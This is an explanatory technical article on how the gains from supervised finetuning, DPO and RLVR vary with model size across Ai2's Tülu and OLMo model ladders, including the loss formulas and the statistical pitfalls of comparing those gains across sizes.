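# How the effects of preference tuning and reinforcement learning vary with model size in Ai2's Tülu and OLMo models

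## The models, the training stages and the tests

Tülu and OLMo are two families of language models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute in Seattle. A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Developers build such a model in two phases. Pretraining on a very large body of text yields a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In Ai2's recent models post-training has three stages:

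- supervised finetuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example answers;
- direct preference optimization (DPO), in which it learns to favour the better of two answers;
- reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer and only correct ones earn reward.

SFT, preference finetuning and RLVR are still the standard tools. Lambert (2026) names them as the field's three optimization methods in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*.

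Models also differ in size, measured in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. A 7B model has seven billion of them. Developers test data and settings on small models and then use the best ones on large models, so it matters whether post-training works the same way at every size. Testing on small models takes much less computing. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) reports that SFT took six hours on 32 graphics processors for the 8B model and fifty hours on 64 processors for the 70B model, nearly seventeen times as much computing.

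Outsiders can rarely check whether findings from small models carry over to large ones, because most developers publish little beyond the finished model. In November 2024, Lambert and colleagues looked at the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, and found none with publicly released post-training data. Ai2 releases the data, the code, most of the settings and a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) after each stage. Anyone can therefore run the same test on a small model and a large one, before and after a stage such as DPO.

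### Four ladders

A ladder is a set of models of different sizes that a developer releases together and trains with nearly the same recipe. The recipe consists of the data, algorithm, settings and stopping rule for each training stage. Ai2 has released four ladders that include checkpoints from between the stages.

| Ladder | Released | Sizes | Base models | Checkpoints after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
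| Tülu 2 | November 2023 | 7B, 13B, 70B | Llama 2, from Meta | SFT, DPO |
| Tülu 3 | November 2024; 405B in January 2025 | 8B, 70B, 405B | Llama 3.1, from Meta | SFT, DPO, RLVR |
| OLMo 2 | November 2024 (7B, 13B); March 2025 (32B); April 2025 (1B) | 1B, 7B, 13B, 32B | Ai2's own | SFT, DPO, RLVR |
| Olmo 3 | November 2025; Olmo 3.1 in December 2025 | 7B, 32B | Ai2's own | SFT, DPO, RLVR |

Tülu 2 is the simplest of the four. In *Camels in a Changing Climate*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023) finetuned every size of Llama 2 on the same mixture of 326,154 examples, then ran DPO on one public preference dataset, UltraFeedback. To their knowledge, their 70B model was the largest DPO-trained model released at the time. Tülu 2 has no reinforcement learning stage, so it provides evidence only about preference tuning.

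Tülu 3 introduced RLVR, at first for 8B and 70B models. Two months later, Ai2 extended the work to the largest Llama 3.1 model, at 405B. Ai2's *Scaling the Tülu 3 post-training recipes* (2025) states that the main purpose was to stress-test RLVR at that size, and describes the recipe as very similar to the one for the smaller models. Some of the differences are directly relevant to the comparison between sizes.

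The OLMo 2 base models are also Ai2's, so their pretraining data is public too. Post-training follows Tülu 3 with adjustments. Ai2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B SFT*, the description published with the smallest model's first checkpoint, mentions an OLMo-specific variant of the Tülu 3 dataset. Ai2's *OLMo 2 32B* (2025) names a revised recipe, Tülu 3.1, for the largest model.

Ai2 trained two versions of Olmo 3 from each base model, a Think version that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers and an Instruct version for ordinary conversation. According to Wolfe's *Olmo 3 and the Open LLM Renaissance*, both sizes go through SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning. The 32B Instruct model was not released until Olmo 3.1, and VentureBeat reported that Ai2 made it by applying the 7B Instruct recipe to the larger model. The 7B model also has a third version, RL-Zero, which Ai2 trained by applying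 reinforcement learning directly to the base model. *Represented but misread* (2026), an outside study that follows the 7B checkpoints stage by stage, uses all three versions.

Ai2's closest releases of 2026 do not add a fifth ladder. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) describes a model with a new architecture at a single size, 7B. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* presents five models from 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, released on 30 November 2026 with one shared recipe and 1,707 intermediate checkpoints. Those checkpoints all come from the phases that produce a base model. Ai2 also tried SFT and reinforcement learning on Olmicro models and published scores, but Junghwan Park's summary *Olmicro* (2026) notes that the release contains neither the post-trained models nor the code for post-training them. Someone else could build a small ladder by post-training the Olmicro base models.

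### Supervised finetuning

The data for SFT are pairs of a prompt $x$ and an example answer $y$. Training raises the probability that the model gives to the example answer, one token at a time. The loss, the quantity that training drives down, is

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $|y|$ for the number of tokens in the answer, $y_t$ for its $t$-th token and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before that one. $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model assigns. (Researchers in reinforcement learning call a model in this role a policy, hence the letter.) If the model already gives every token of the example a probability near 1, the loss is near zero and little changes.

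Tülu 3's SFT mixture draws on 939,344 prompts, with answers from people or from strong models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o. Lambert and colleagues found that common training software switched between two ways of weighting answers in the loss, depending on how it split up a batch. One way is to average the loss within each answer and then across answers. In a batch with one answer of 100 tokens and one of 300, each answer then counts for half. The other is to sum the loss over all tokens, in which case the longer answer counts for three quarters. They chose the sum, so that every token counts equally.

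SFT only ever shows the model answers to copy. Nothing in the loss marks one of two plausible answers as the worse one.

### Direct preference optimization

Each item of preference data holds a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$. A judge picks the chosen answer. The judge can be a person, but Ai2 usually uses another language model. The answers for Tülu 2 came from other developers' models. For Tülu 3, Ai2 also collected on-policy data, which are answers written by the model being trained or by an earlier checkpoint of it. Ai2 used the SFT checkpoint.

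The older way to use such pairs has two steps. The developer first trains a reward model, a separate network that gives each answer a score $r(x,y)$, so that chosen answers outscore rejected ones. The developer then trains the language model to earn high scores without drifting too far from where it began:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

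The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average, here over answers that the model itself samples. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting checkpoint. The second term contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's output distribution has moved from its starting point:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

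The KL divergence between the trained model and the reference model is zero when the two agree exactly, and it grows as the trained model favours answers that the reference model would seldom give. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily training penalises this divergence.

DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, reaches the same optimum without a separate reward model. The trick is a piece of algebra. For any reward $r$, the best solution to the problem above is

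$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The awkward term $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one subtracts the reward of the rejected answer from that of the chosen one. What remains goes straight into the loss that would have trained the reward model:

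$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

$D$ is the preference dataset and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the chosen answer gains more probability, relative to the reference model, than the rejected answer does. DPO takes little compute because the model only computes probabilities for existing answers during training, without generating new ones.

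The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so a long answer can build up a large log-ratio from tiny changes per token. Lambert and colleagues compared several variants and chose length-normalized DPO, which divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens in the answer:

$$u(y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\,\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}, \qquad L_{\text{LN-DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[u(y_c) - u(y_r)]\big)\Big]$$

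Here $u(y)$ is the average log-ratio per token, and $\mathbb{E}$ is again an average over the preference dataset.

For example, suppose the chosen answer has 200 tokens and the rejected one has 50. Before training, both log-ratios are zero, so $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5 and both losses are 0.693. Now suppose training raises the log-probability of every token in both answers by 0.02. The log-ratios become 4 for the chosen answer and 1 for the rejected one. Under the standard loss, with $\beta = 0.1$, the difference is $0.1 \times (4 - 1) = 0.3$, and the loss drops to 0.554 even though every token's log-probability rose by the same amount. Under the normalized loss, the average log-ratio per token is 0.02 for both answers, so the difference is zero and the loss stays at 0.693.

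If training instead raises the log-probability of each chosen token by 0.02 and lowers that of each rejected token by 0.02, both losses fall, the standard one to 0.474. The normalized loss needs a larger $\beta$ because averages per token are much smaller than sums. With $\beta = 5$, the difference is $5 \times 0.04 = 0.2$ and the loss is 0.598. The standard loss weights every token by $\beta$, while the normalized loss divides $\beta$ by the answer's length, so a token in the 200-token answer has a weight of $5/200 = 0.025$ and a token in the 50-token answer has a weight of $5/50 = 0.1$, four times as much.

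Length normalization removes the advantage an answer gets in the loss merely for being long. But if the judge tends to choose longer answers, the preference pairs are still biased towards them.

### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

RLVR keeps the objective with the KL penalty and replaces the reward model with a program:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[v(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big), \qquad v(x,y) = \begin{cases} 10 & \text{if } y \text{ is correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

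The reference model is now the DPO checkpoint. For a mathematics problem, the program extracts the final answer from the model's text and compares it with the known solution. For an instruction such as "use exactly three paragraphs", it counts the paragraphs. There is no partial credit, and a faulty derivation that ends in the right number receives the full 10.

A model that solves a given problem 40% of the time receives an average reward of 4, and raising that rate to 50% adds 1. With $\beta = 0.05$, the penalty cancels that gain once the KL divergence has grown by 20. A smaller $\beta$ allows a larger divergence for the same gain.

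Unlike DPO, this stage requires the model to generate new answers throughout training. Each answer that the program checks and the algorithm uses is called an episode, and developers measure the length of a run in episodes. The reward arrives only at the end of an answer, so the algorithm has to assign credit to individual tokens. Ai2 has used two methods for this.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues published in 2017, trains a second network alongside the first. This value model reads a half-finished answer and predicts the reward to come. Say it predicts 4. If the answer turns out correct, the result beats the prediction by 6, and PPO raises the probability of the tokens that followed; if the answer is wrong, the result falls short by 4, and PPO lowers it. (This leaves out the KL term and some smoothing across tokens.) The surplus or shortfall is the advantage,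 $A_t$. PPO also limits how much one batch of answers can change the model, by maximizing

$$\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big)\Big], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

$\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the version of the model that generated the answers, $\rho_t$ is the factor by which the probability of token $t$ has changed since then, and $\varepsilon$ is a small number, often 0.2. The clip function keeps $\rho_t$ between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, so once a token's probability has changed by about a fifth in the favoured direction, changing it further does not increase the objective until the next batch.

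A value model costs memory and computing time, enough that Ai2 paired its 405B model with a value model of only 8B. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, does away with it. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

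where $G$ is the number of answers and $r_i$ the reward of the $i$-th. Take eight answers of which two are correct. The rewards average 2.5 with a standard deviation of 4.33, so each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. When all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every reward equals the average and the prompt contributes no advantage at all. Which prompts are useful therefore depends on how good the model already is.

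Ai2 trained Tülu 3 with PPO. For OLMo 2, the copy of Ai2's model card at FriendliAI, a hosting company, lists PPO for the two middle sizes and GRPO for the smallest and the largest.

### The tests

Ai2 did not run the same tests on every model family. It tested both Tülu 2 and Tülu 3 on GSM8K and AlpacaEval, though it used different versions of AlpacaEval. It also tested Tülu 2 on MT-Bench, TydiQA and ToxiGen, and Tülu 3 on MATH and IFEval. GSM8K consists of grade-school math word problems whose answers are single numbers, and MATH consists of harder problems from school math competitions. Both scores are the percentage of correct final answers. IFEval measures whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit or a required number of paragraphs, and covers 25 types of constraint.

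GSM8K, MATH and IFEval all overlap by design with RLVR in Tülu 3, which uses prompts from the training portions of GSM8K and MATH and prompts with constraints like those in IFEval. A gain on these tests shows that RLVR improved the skills it trained, but it is weaker evidence of a general improvement.

No program can check answers in open-ended conversation, so a strong language model judges them. AlpacaEval 1 gives the model 805 prompts and reports how often GPT-4 prefers its answer to one from Davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. AlpacaEval 2 compares the answers with those of a stronger model, GPT-4 Turbo, and reports a length-controlled win rate, which is statistically adjusted so that longer answers gain no advantage. The two scores are not interchangeable, because a model can win most comparisons on AlpacaEval 1 but only a minority on AlpacaEval 2. MT-Bench has 80 two-part conversations,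 and GPT-4 grades each reply from 1 to 10.

TydiQA tests reading comprehension in a range of languages. Ivison and colleagues gave the model the passage containing the answer and scored the word overlap between its reply and the correct answer. They also used ToxiGen, a set of prompts designed to draw out hateful text about particular groups. The score is the percentage of replies that a classifier marks as toxic, so ToxiGen is the only one of the seven tests where lower is better. From Tülu 3 on, Ai2 reports a broader safety score, which averages six tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests. Some of the six also test whether it answers harmless ones.

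Ai2's overall averages also include tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming, such as MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects), BigBenchHard (difficult reasoning puzzles) and HumanEval (writing short Python functions).

The stage gain on a test is a model's score after a training stage minus its score before that stage, at one size. A ladder with three sizes gives three gains per test for DPO and, where the stage exists, three for RLVR. Comparing these gains can show whether a stage does more, less or something different in a larger model. The gains might rise with size if a larger model has more ability for the training to bring out, or shrink if SFT has already brought the larger model close to the maximum score. The pattern across tests might also change with size. For instance, DPO might raise conversation scores at every size but lower scores in other languages only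 at some.

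## What a comparison across model sizes can and cannot show

Write $G_s$ for the stage gain of a model of size $s$. The difference between the gains at two sizes is

$$D = G_{\text{large}} - G_{\text{small}}$$

If DPO takes a 7B model from 50% to 58% and a 70B model from 70% to 75%, the gains are 8 and 5 percentage points and $D$ is −3. Statisticians would call this an interaction between size and stage. Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of interaction*, use the term whenever the separate effects of two factors are not additive, and caution that it implies no particular mechanism.

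A gain measured across a single training stage can be attributed to that stage with fair confidence, apart from errors in the test, because the checkpoints before and after it share all their earlier training. The effect of size can't be isolated this way, because nobody can turn an 8B model into a 70B one. Berrington de González and Cox call such a factor intrinsic, like a patient's sex in a drug trial, and recommend looking at the treatment's effect separately at each level of the factor. In one of their examples, a study of coffee and Parkinson's disease, men who drank six or more cups a week had about a third of the risk of men who drank none (a relative risk of 0.34), while women showed no reduction (1.09). An average over both sexes would be meaningless, and so can a DPO gain averaged over 7B and 70B models.

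### A fixed recipe or a retuned one

We can use $D$ to answer two causal questions. The fixed-recipe question is how the gain changes when only the model's size changes. The retuned question is how the gain changes with size when the developer looks for the best recipe at each size. Someone about to train a large model mostly cares about the retuned question, since they will adjust the settings anyway. The fixed-recipe question matters to someone who wants to know whether large networks respond differently to the same training.

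The fixed-recipe question corresponds to what *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013) defines as a controlled direct effect: the change in an outcome when one variable changes and all the others stay at chosen values. The catch, as *Clarifying causal mediation analysis* (2020) points out, is that this effect depends on which values one chooses. Here are some invented gains, in percentage points:

| | High learning rate | Low learning rate |
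|---|---|---|
| Small model | 4 | 2 |
| Large model | 1 | 4 |

The learning rate sets how far each update moves the parameters. $D$ is −3 when both sizes use the high rate and +2 when both use the low rate. If the developer picks the better rate for each model, both gain 4 points and $D$ is zero. The same four training runs therefore support the conclusion that DPO does less for large models, that it does more for them, or that size makes no difference, depending on how the learning rate is chosen.

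Real learning rates behave in much this way. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, ran DPO with Ai2's Dolci preference data on five sizes of Qwen3, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. Averaged over eleven tests, the best learning rates they tried were:

| Size | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best learning rate | $4\times10^{-6}$ | $8\times10^{-6}$ | $2\times10^{-6}$ | $1\times10^{-6}$ | $4\times10^{-7}$ |

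The best learning rate falls twentyfold between 1.7B and 14B. At 4B, DPO with good settings raised the model's Elo rating, a score based on head-to-head comparisons, by 176 points over the SFT checkpoint. The best and worst settings were 295 points apart, and the worst left the model rated below the SFT checkpoint. The settings that Mahadik and colleagues selected at 1.7B were the worst of the nine they compared at 4B.

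The best learning rate also depended on the type of test. At 8B, $4\times10^{-7}$ worked best on conversation tests, and a rate ten times higher worked best on fixed-answer tests. Each setting had only one training run, so the exact values are uncertain, but a twentyfold range is hard to attribute to chance.

Not every method has this problem. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that the best SFT learning rate stayed at $10^{-3}$ from 0.6B to 32B with LoRA, a technique that trains small added matrices instead of the whole network. In *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026), whose experiments include DPO on OLMo 2 7B, the best rate fell as more of a model's layers were trained, by an amount that depended on the number format. Quadrupling the number of trained layers cut the best rate roughly fourfold in 32-bit arithmetic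 but only twofold in 16-bit bfloat16. Because those experiments vary the number of trained layers within a model, they are only suggestive about differences between models.

The choice of training settings has misled researchers about the effects of scale before. Kaplan and colleagues in 2020 and Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022 published conflicting laws for how large a base model to train on a given computing budget. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) traced part of the conflict to the length of the warmup, the opening phase in which the learning rate rises, and to how each team tuned its settings.

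Ai2 changed some settings between model sizes, including the learning rate, so comparisons across its models come closer to answering the retuned question. The answer still depends on how much tuning each size received. A developer who tries thirty recipes on a small model and three on a large one will probably find a better recipe for the small model, and $D$ will then partly reflect the unequal search.

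### Three scales for a gain

Even when the recipe is not in dispute, there are several ways to measure a gain. The simplest is the difference in percentage points. Another is the share of errors that the stage removes. A third is the odds ratio, where the odds are the number of right answers per wrong answer, so a score of 75% gives odds of 3. In the invented example below, a small model goes from 50% to 75%, and the large model has two possible outcomes.

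| Model | Before | After | Percentage points | Errors removed | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 50% | 75% | 25 | 50% | 3.0 |
| Large, outcome A | 75% | 87.5% | 12.5 | 50% | 2.3 |
| Large, outcome B | 75% | 90% | 15 | 60% | 3.0 |

In outcome A, the stage halves the errors in both models, but the larger model has a smaller gain in points and a smaller odds ratio. When a stage removes the same share of errors from two models, this is always true of the one that started with the higher score. In outcome B, the larger model gains fewer points but loses a larger share of its errors, and the odds ratio is the same for both models. Whether the stage has a smaller, larger or equal effect on the larger model in outcome B therefore depends on which measure is used.

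Whether two factors appear to interact can depend on the scale used to measure their effects. Berrington de González and Cox discuss a study in which smoking multiplied the risk of lung cancer by 21.7, heavy asbestos exposure by 10.2 and the two together by 43.1. The combined figure would be 30.9 if the extra risks added up and 221.3 if the risks multiplied, so the observed figure is somewhat above the first prediction and far below the second. A significance test does not settle which scale is right. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) simulates data with no interaction on a logarithmic scale and finds a statistically significant interaction in the same data on the original scale.

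A difference in sign is more robust, because if a stage raises the small model's score and lowers the large model's, no rescaling that preserves the order of scores can make the effects equal. When the effects differ only in size, the right scale depends on the purpose of the comparison. Percentage points, which Ai2 uses to report its scores, measure how many more questions per hundred the model gets right. The share of errors removed is useful when few points remain to gain, but it makes little sense for AlpacaEval, because losing a comparison with GPT-4 Turbo is not an error in the same way as a wrong answer to an arithmetic problem.

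### Error from the choice of questions

A benchmark contains a limited number of questions, and a different set of equally hard ones would give a slightly different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger pool. For a test that marks each of $n$ answers right or wrong, a score of $p$ then has a standard error of

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

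and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score. At a score of 80%, the standard error is 0.6 points on MATH (5,000 questions), 1.1 on GSM8K (1,319), 1.7 on IFEval (541) and 3.1 on a test with 164 questions, the length of HumanEval. The formula assumes that questions are independent. Reading tests often ask several questions about one passage, and for one such test, DROP, Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34.

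A gain is a difference between two scores, $A$ and $B$, and its standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2 + \mathrm{SE}_B^2 - 2\,r\,\mathrm{SE}_A\,\mathrm{SE}_B}$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two checkpoints' results, question by question. Checkpoints tend to find the same questions hard, so $r$ is usually positive and the error smaller than it would be with two separate sets of questions. On GSM8K, with both scores near 80%, the standard error of a gain is 1.6 points if $r$ is 0 and 1.1 if $r$ is 0.5.

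$D$ involves four scores. If each gain has a standard error of 1.1 and the errors in the two gains are independent, $D$ has a standard error of 1.6 and a 95% interval of about ±3 points. A reader who has only the published averages cannot calculate $r$. Setting $r$ to zero throughout widens the interval to ±4.3 points. With Ai2's models, anyone can get a better estimate by rerunning the test on all four checkpoints and comparing the results question by question.

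### Variation between training runs

The standard error from any of these formulas describes only the model that was trained and doesn't include random variation between training runs. The random seed determines, among other things, the order of the training data, so changing the seed produces a different model.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, finetuned a model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed, and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The range of 7.7 points was larger than any effect of data or recipe they had measured. They calculate that detecting a difference of 6.3 points with that much variation would take about 11 runs of each recipe. *Why2Speak* (2026) repeated a reinforcement learning experiment with three seeds, and the effect of training for accuracy changed sign between them (+0.046, −0.070 and +0.110).

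Lambert and colleagues measured how much scores vary between seeds in the Tülu ladder, but only for SFT. Five seeds at 8B gave average scores between 59.8 and 60.1, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. Three seeds at 70B gave 70.0, 71.8 and 72.6, with a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. Three runs are too few to establish that larger models vary more, and *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) found the opposite for reinforcement learning on programming tasks, with a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.0 points at 7B and less than 0.5 at 32B. It is therefore unsafe to assume that the variation measured on a small model holds for a large one.

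One run per size gives no estimate of this variation. The same problem arises in medical trials that cover several hospitals but give no way to measure chance variation within each. Berrington de González and Cox explain that the differences in the treatment's effect between hospitals must then serve as the estimate of error. Likewise, in a ladder, one cannot distinguish a real $D$ from chance variation between runs. If gains varied between runs with a standard deviation of 1.3 points at both sizes, a study would need about nine runs per size to detect a $D$ of 2 points with 90% probability.

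Saved checkpoints from a single training run can partly substitute for repeated runs if there are many of them. *Signal and Noise* (2025) found that the variation among the last few checkpoints of a run closely tracked the variation between runs with different starting parameters ($R^2 = 0.82$) or a different data order ($R^2 = 0.86$). That result comes from training base models and may not carry over to DPO or RLVR.

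### Choosing the checkpoint on the reported test

Developers usually save several checkpoints during a stage and keep the one with the best score. If they then report its score on the same test, that score is too high on average, because the best of several noisy scores tends to have benefited from luck. With ten equally good checkpoints whose scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest score will exceed the true one by about 1.5 points on average. Real checkpoints from one run make many of the same mistakes, which makes the overestimate smaller.

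Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured the bias from picking the best-scoring checkpoint across 75 finetuning runs. They split each test in half, picked the best checkpoint on one half, and compared it with the run's final checkpoint on both halves. The chosen checkpoint was 1.33 points better on the half used to choose it and 0.05 points better on the other half, so nearly all of the apparent improvement was luck. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the same bias adds between 0.09 and 3.86 points to the top leaderboard score on 14 benchmarks.

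Lambert and colleagues tested their 8B RLVR run every 100 training steps and chose the final checkpoint for its performance on MATH and IFEval. Their reported gains on those two tests are therefore probably somewhat too large. This bias carries over into $D$ unless it is equal at both sizes, which is unlikely if the developer compared more checkpoints at one size or chose them on different tests. Lambert and colleagues also set aside seven tests to use only on final models, including DeepMind Mathematics and a variant of IFEval with new constraints, so scores on those tests don't have this bias.

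Choosing the best seed has a related effect. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) showed that the best of many runs scores well above the expected score of a single run. For Tülu 3, the SFT model that Ai2 kept was 0.2 points above the average of its seeds at 8B and 1.1 points above at 70B. To the extent that the 1.1 points came from luck on the test questions, they raised the baseline for DPO at 70B without making the model better, and so lowered the measured DPO gain.

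### One score in two gains

Where a ladder has three stages, the score of the DPO checkpoint enters two gains with opposite signs:

$$G_{\text{DPO}} = Y_{\text{DPO}} - Y_{\text{SFT}}, \qquad G_{\text{RLVR}} = Y_{\text{RLVR}} - Y_{\text{DPO}}$$

If a model's true scores after SFT, DPO and RLVR are 60, 64 and 66, but an unlucky set of test questions lowers the measured DPO score to 62, the gains appear to be +2 from DPO and +4 from RLVR instead of +4 and +2. RLVR then looks like the more effective stage. Both gains depend on the DPO score, so an error in it raises one and lowers the other. When the errors in the three scores are independent and equally large, the errors in the two gains have a correlation of −0.5. A comparison across model sizes can therefore seem to show that RLVR helps most at the sizes where DPO helped least, even if the effects of the two stages are unrelated.

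Medical researchers call this mathematical coupling. *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score* (Clifton and Clifton, 2019) shows that a patient's improvement always correlates with the starting score, usually negatively. *Proportional Recovery After Stroke* describes the standard example, in which the scores before and after treatment are unrelated but the starting score and improvement still have a correlation of −0.71.

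The dip after DPO can also be real. Suppose a small model scores 60 after SFT, 64 after DPO and 66 after RLVR, while a large one scores 80, 77 and 83. RLVR adds 2 points to the small model and 6 to the large one, but half of the large model's gain makes up for what it lost in DPO. From SFT to the end of training, the small model gains 6 points and the large one only 3, so the larger RLVR gain doesn't show that the large model benefited more overall. Ai2's MATH scores at 405B also dip after DPO and then rise after RLVR.

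The total gain, $Y_{\text{RLVR}} - Y_{\text{SFT}}$, does not include the DPO score, so it is a useful check on any RLVR gain that follows a drop in score at the DPO stage. Retesting the DPO checkpoint on new questions of the same kind would help show whether the drop was due to chance.

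## What changed between sizes besides size

Ai2's release documents give most of the settings for each stage. The table below uses them to list how the models of a ladder differ, apart from size, up to the end of DPO. It leaves out the reinforcement learning stage, where the data, algorithm and length of training also differ. Where a cell gives several values without naming sizes, they run from the smallest model to the largest.

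| Ladder | Base models | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 2: 7B, 13B, 70B | Llama 2, 2 trillion tokens at each size | Same data; learning rate $2\times10^{-5}$ at 7B and 13B, $1\times10^{-5}$ at 70B | Same data and settings; learning rate $5\times10^{-7}$ |
| Tülu 3: 8B, 70B, 405B | Llama 3.1 | Same data; learning rates $5\times10^{-6}$, $2\times10^{-6}$, $2\times10^{-6}$; batch sizes 128, 128, 256 | 271,409 pairs, 334,302 pairs, a separate 405B mixture; learning rates $5\times10^{-7}$, $2\times10^{-7}$, $2\times10^{-7}$; batch sizes 128, 128, 256 |
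| OLMo 2: 1B, 7B, 13B, 32B | 4.05, 4.05, 5.6 and 6.6 trillion tokens; different attention design at 32B | 939,104 prompts at 7B and 13B; 866,138 at 1B and 32B | Preference data built separately by size; learning rate $1\times10^{-6}$ at 7B, $8\times10^{-7}$ at 13B, $2\times10^{-6}$ at 32B |
| Olmo 3 Think: 7B, 32B | 5.93 and 5.5 trillion tokens; different attention design at 32B | A separate dataset for each size | 150,000 and 200,000 pairs |

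The batch size is the number of examples the model processes before each update of its parameters.

### Tülu 2

Tülu 2's training recipe varies the least with model size. Ivison and colleagues ran SFT on the same mixture for two epochs (passes through the data) at every size. For DPO, they used UltraFeedback pairs, three epochs, a batch size of 32, $\beta = 0.1$ and a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$ at every size. The appendix lists one exception, an SFT learning rate half as high at 70B as at the other two sizes. DPO gains are measured from the SFT checkpoint, so this difference can affect them only by changing where DPO starts.

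The DPO settings came from Zephyr-Beta, a 7B model that other researchers had built on Mistral. Ivison and colleagues were surprised that the settings also worked at 70B. But if the best learning rate falls with size, as it did in the experiments by Mahadik and colleagues, the rate used, $5\times10^{-7}$, may have suited the 70B model less well than the 7B. Tülu 2 is therefore good evidence of how DPO's effects vary with size under a fixed recipe, but poor evidence of how they would vary if the recipe were retuned for each size.

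The same preference pairs may teach different models different things. When Lambert and colleagues later replaced UltraFeedback with their own best mixture, the average score after DPO rose by 1.8 points at 8B and 3.3 at 70B. They hypothesize that most UltraFeedback answers came from models weaker than the 70B model they were training. If so, outdated data could partly explain a small DPO gain in a large model. The problem was probably milder for Tülu 2, whose 70B model started from the weaker Llama 2.

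Every GSM8K score that Ivison and colleagues report in the Tülu 2 paper is a multiple of 0.5, which suggests that they used 200 questions instead of the full 1,319. If so, the standard error at a score of 50% would be 3.5 points.

### How Ai2 builds preference pairs

For Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues generated new preference pairs with a method adapted from UltraFeedback. For each prompt, they picked four models at random from a pool of open and proprietary ones and had each write an answer. GPT-4o then rated every answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest mean rating became the chosen one, and the rejected one was picked at random from the answers with lower means.

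Suppose four answers have mean ratings of 4.75, 4.25, 3.5 and 2. The first is the chosen answer, and any of the other three may be the rejected one, so the gap in ratings could be 0.5, 1.25 or 2.75. DPO's loss uses only the label saying which answer was chosen, so it treats all three gaps the same.

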